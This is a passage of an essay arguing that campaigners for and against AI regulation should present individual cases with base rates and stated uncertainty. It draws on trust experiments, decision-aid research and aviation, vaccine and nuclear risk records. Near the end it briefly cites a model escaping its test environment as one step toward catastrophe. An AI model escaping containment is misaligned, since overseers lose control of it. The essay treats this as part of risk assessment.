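> A surgeon with Castleman disease was about to enter hospice when a computer ranked an arthritis drug first among about 4,000 possible treatments. He was in remission within weeks. Laboratory research had also suggested this kind of drug, so his doctors might have tried it without AI. We chose his case because the treatment worked, and we don't know how many patients have tried a highly ranked drug without success or been harmed by one. A few thousand people a year may have a flare-up as dangerous as his. No AI law delayed his treatment. We ask for public money to test old drugs that AI suggests, with results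 published for every patient.

The appeal about Raine no longer includes a call for a ban, although a campaigner could still propose one with separate evidence about its net effect. The surgeon's story no longer supports an argument against regulating AI.

These versions are too long for most advertisements. A short advertisement can still limit its request to what the case supports, for example "His parents say a chatbot's safeguards failed. Make companies test them" or "AI helped find one man's drug. Let's test it for others." The advertisement could link to the full version.

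### Evidence that such rules work

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested Blastland's five rules together in two British experiments. In the first, 1,959 people unvaccinated against COVID-19 read either a text that encouraged vaccination or a balanced one with trial results, side effects and unknowns. The two groups rated their texts about equally trustworthy (averages of 5.28 and 5.39 on a seven-point scale) and were about equally willing to get vaccinated.

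The second experiment, with 1,034 people, was about building a nuclear power plant. Readers trusted the balanced text (4.92) slightly more than the one-sided text (4.70), which came from government documents. But the one-sided text produced more support for the plant. The researchers didn't measure support before people read the texts, so the one-sided text may have increased it, the balanced text may have reduced it, or both.

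In both experiments, people with doubts about the technology trusted the balanced text more, but the strongest supporters of vaccines trusted the persuasive text slightly more. Kerr and colleagues tested only messages in favor of a technology and did not compare individual stories, so their results don't show how people would respond to a balanced warning about AI.

Admitting uncertainty may matter more when the evidence changes. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a statement from an invented health authority that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When the statement turned out to be wrong, people trusted the authority more if it had explained the uncertainty at the start, Dries told Undark (*Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication*, 2024). This matters for AI because a claim about what systems can do may be out of date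 within months. But *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) proposed that admitting uncertainty makes people trust a message less when the message supports what they already believe. A campaign's own supporters may therefore be the readers who least want caveats.

Doctors have long debated whether to include patients' stories in decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that explain treatment options. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) asked people to imagine having angina and choose between bypass surgery, which worked for 75% of patients, and a balloon procedure, which worked for 50%. Everyone saw these success rates, but fewer people chose surgery when the patients' stories included one success and one failure for each treatment than when the mix of stories matched the rates. The stories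 had much less influence when people saw a picture showing how many patients in a hundred each treatment helped.

This suggests refining the rule about how campaigners choose cases. Readers who see a newspaper print one chatbot death beside one chatbot rescue could conclude that the two are equally common, even though the pairing may seem fair. The newspaper would do better to add a picture of the rates if they are known, and otherwise to state that the pairing does not show how common either outcome is. More generally, Bekker and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies of decision aids and found too little evidence to tell whether adding patients' stories helps people make informed decisions.

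Showing people options side by side can correct some judgments. Kahneman and Ritov found that people who considered one cause at a time offered more money to protect dolphins than to check farmworkers for skin cancer, while people who saw both favored the farmworkers. Kogut and Ritov found that people no longer favored a single child over a group when they had to choose between them. But comparison doesn't remove every preference for concentrated victims, as Jenni and Loewenstein found with two road safety programs.

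Citizens' juries allow more time for comparison. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. After hearing from experts and deliberating, the jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but gave explanations more weight in hiring and criminal justice. They could evidently judge AI one use at a time instead of being for or against all of it. The juries had no comparison group that saw only emotional stories, so they don't show that deliberation corrects their influence. Nobody appears to have tested all eight rules together on appeals about AI.

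### Turning cases into data

Individual campaigners often cannot follow the rules because nobody has collected the numbers. Vaccine regulators faced a real version of Rebecca Smith's case in 1999. They received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants given RotaShield, a new vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea. US officials could not tell from the reports how often this happened, so they suspended the vaccine while researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated infants. The researchers found roughly one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

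The reporting system worked well, but the result also shows why the deaths a vaccine could prevent matter. The virus killed few children in the United States but several hundred thousand a year in poorer countries, where the vaccine's risk might have been well worth taking. Replacement vaccines did not arrive until 2006.

Aviation has systems for learning from individual cases before there are enough of them to compare. The NTSB investigates crashes to find their causes, and US law bars lawyers from using its final reports as evidence in damages suits. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

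A similar body for chatbots could examine complete conversations, with the family's permission, and publish what it found about the product without naming the victim. Much of this evidence now comes out only through lawsuits, and a settlement can end a case before anyone determines what happened. Independent investigators could continue after a settlement. They would need legal access to company records and strict privacy rules, since people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else.

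Existing reporting systems for AI collect useful cases but usually lack something needed to calculate a rate.

| System | What it collects | What a rate would still require |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reports on self-driving cars | Crashes | Miles driven, from every company |
| SB 243 (California), annual reports from July 2027 | How often chatbots refer users to crisis services | Number of users and what happened to them |
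| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incidents at the largest AI developers | Less severe incidents and how much people use each system |
| OECD's incident monitor | Incidents that appear in the news | Incidents nobody reports and how much people use each system |

SB 53, a 2025 law about the most advanced AI models, addresses catastrophes and loss of control, so it probably would not cover a single suicide after a long conversation. SB 243 comes closer to covering such a case because it requires reports of crisis referrals, but a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the chatbot has become better at noticing them. Requiring every self-driving car company to publish its mileage, as Waymo does, would be an easy improvement.

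The OECD's incident monitor has an entry for KitKat titled *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat*. It includes an AI-generated explanation that the cat's death qualifies as an incident because it harmed a community and the shop's property. The entry helps researchers find the case, but it doesn't give Waymo's mileage or a comparison with human drivers. Counting such entries would partly measure which accidents interest journalists.

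Reporting only harm would also give a one-sided picture. Medicine partly addresses selective reporting through trial registration. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients, which makes failures harder to hide. Organizations that use AI to suggest drugs could similarly record each patient before treatment begins and later publish the result. The published results would then include both patients like the surgeon and everyone the method had failed.

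### Whether restraint loses

A campaign that follows these rules may lose to one that doesn't. The nuclear experiment gives reason for this worry, since the less trusted text won more support. Small and colleagues' finding that a lesson about bias reduced donations to the girl gives another, although the effect the lesson was meant to correct failed to replicate.

How much a campaign loses by refusing to exaggerate probably depends on its audience. An advertiser who needs to win a single vote next week may gain from exaggeration. A group that has to return to the same legislators every year has more to lose if they discover it, especially if they were already skeptical. Honest campaigns can still lose, and a campaigner who believes that millions of lives are at stake may think a misleading story is justified. But people on the other side can believe the same about their cause. If both sides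 mislead, the public will have no good reason to trust either, even when one of them is right.

The rules would be fairer if someone other than the campaigners applied them to both sides. A legislative committee could ask every organization that presents a case to submit a page beforehand on how it chose the case, how often such cases occur and what might have happened otherwise. "Nobody knows" would be an acceptable answer. The parent or patient could then testify freely. Newspapers could ask the same questions before printing a company's success story or a lawyer's account of a death. Committees and editors have their own loyalties and would sometimes enforce the rules unevenly, but publishing the answers would let readers notice.

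### Harms and cures without cases

The eight rules don't require a documented victim. Such a requirement would exclude any warning about an unprecedented disaster, as well as any argument about future patients whom AI might cure. But the rules do call for a base rate, and an event that has never happened doesn't have one.

Engineers have dealt with this problem before. In 1975, before any large commercial nuclear plant had suffered a major meltdown, a US government study led by Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance that a reactor's core would melt. The study combined the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves with estimates of human error, and arrived at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers later concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three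 Mile Island partly melted. The accident involved a small leak and operators' mistakes, both of which the study had identified as important sources of danger.

People who warn of an AI catastrophe can likewise describe each step towards it and cite cases where a step has occurred, such as a model escaping its test environment. They cannot yet calculate the probability of the catastrophe as Rasmussen's team did for a meltdown, because nobody has reliable failure rates for the later steps. They should therefore present a figure such as 10% as somebody's judgment, explain the reasons for it and say what evidence would change it. Roeser argues that people may reasonably discuss a nuclear meltdown even if it is very unlikely, because the consequences would be so severe. For the same reason, people may reasonably discuss an AI catastrophe without a precise probability.

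Claims about future cures are easier to check against experience. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, which gives a starting estimate of the chances for a new drug that AI helped design. The drug's supporters can argue that AI improves those chances, but they should show how. The rule about invented victims should also cover invented rescues. A photograph of a child with an incurable disease shows a real need, but a campaigner who uses it to argue for faster AI should add that no treatment exists yet.
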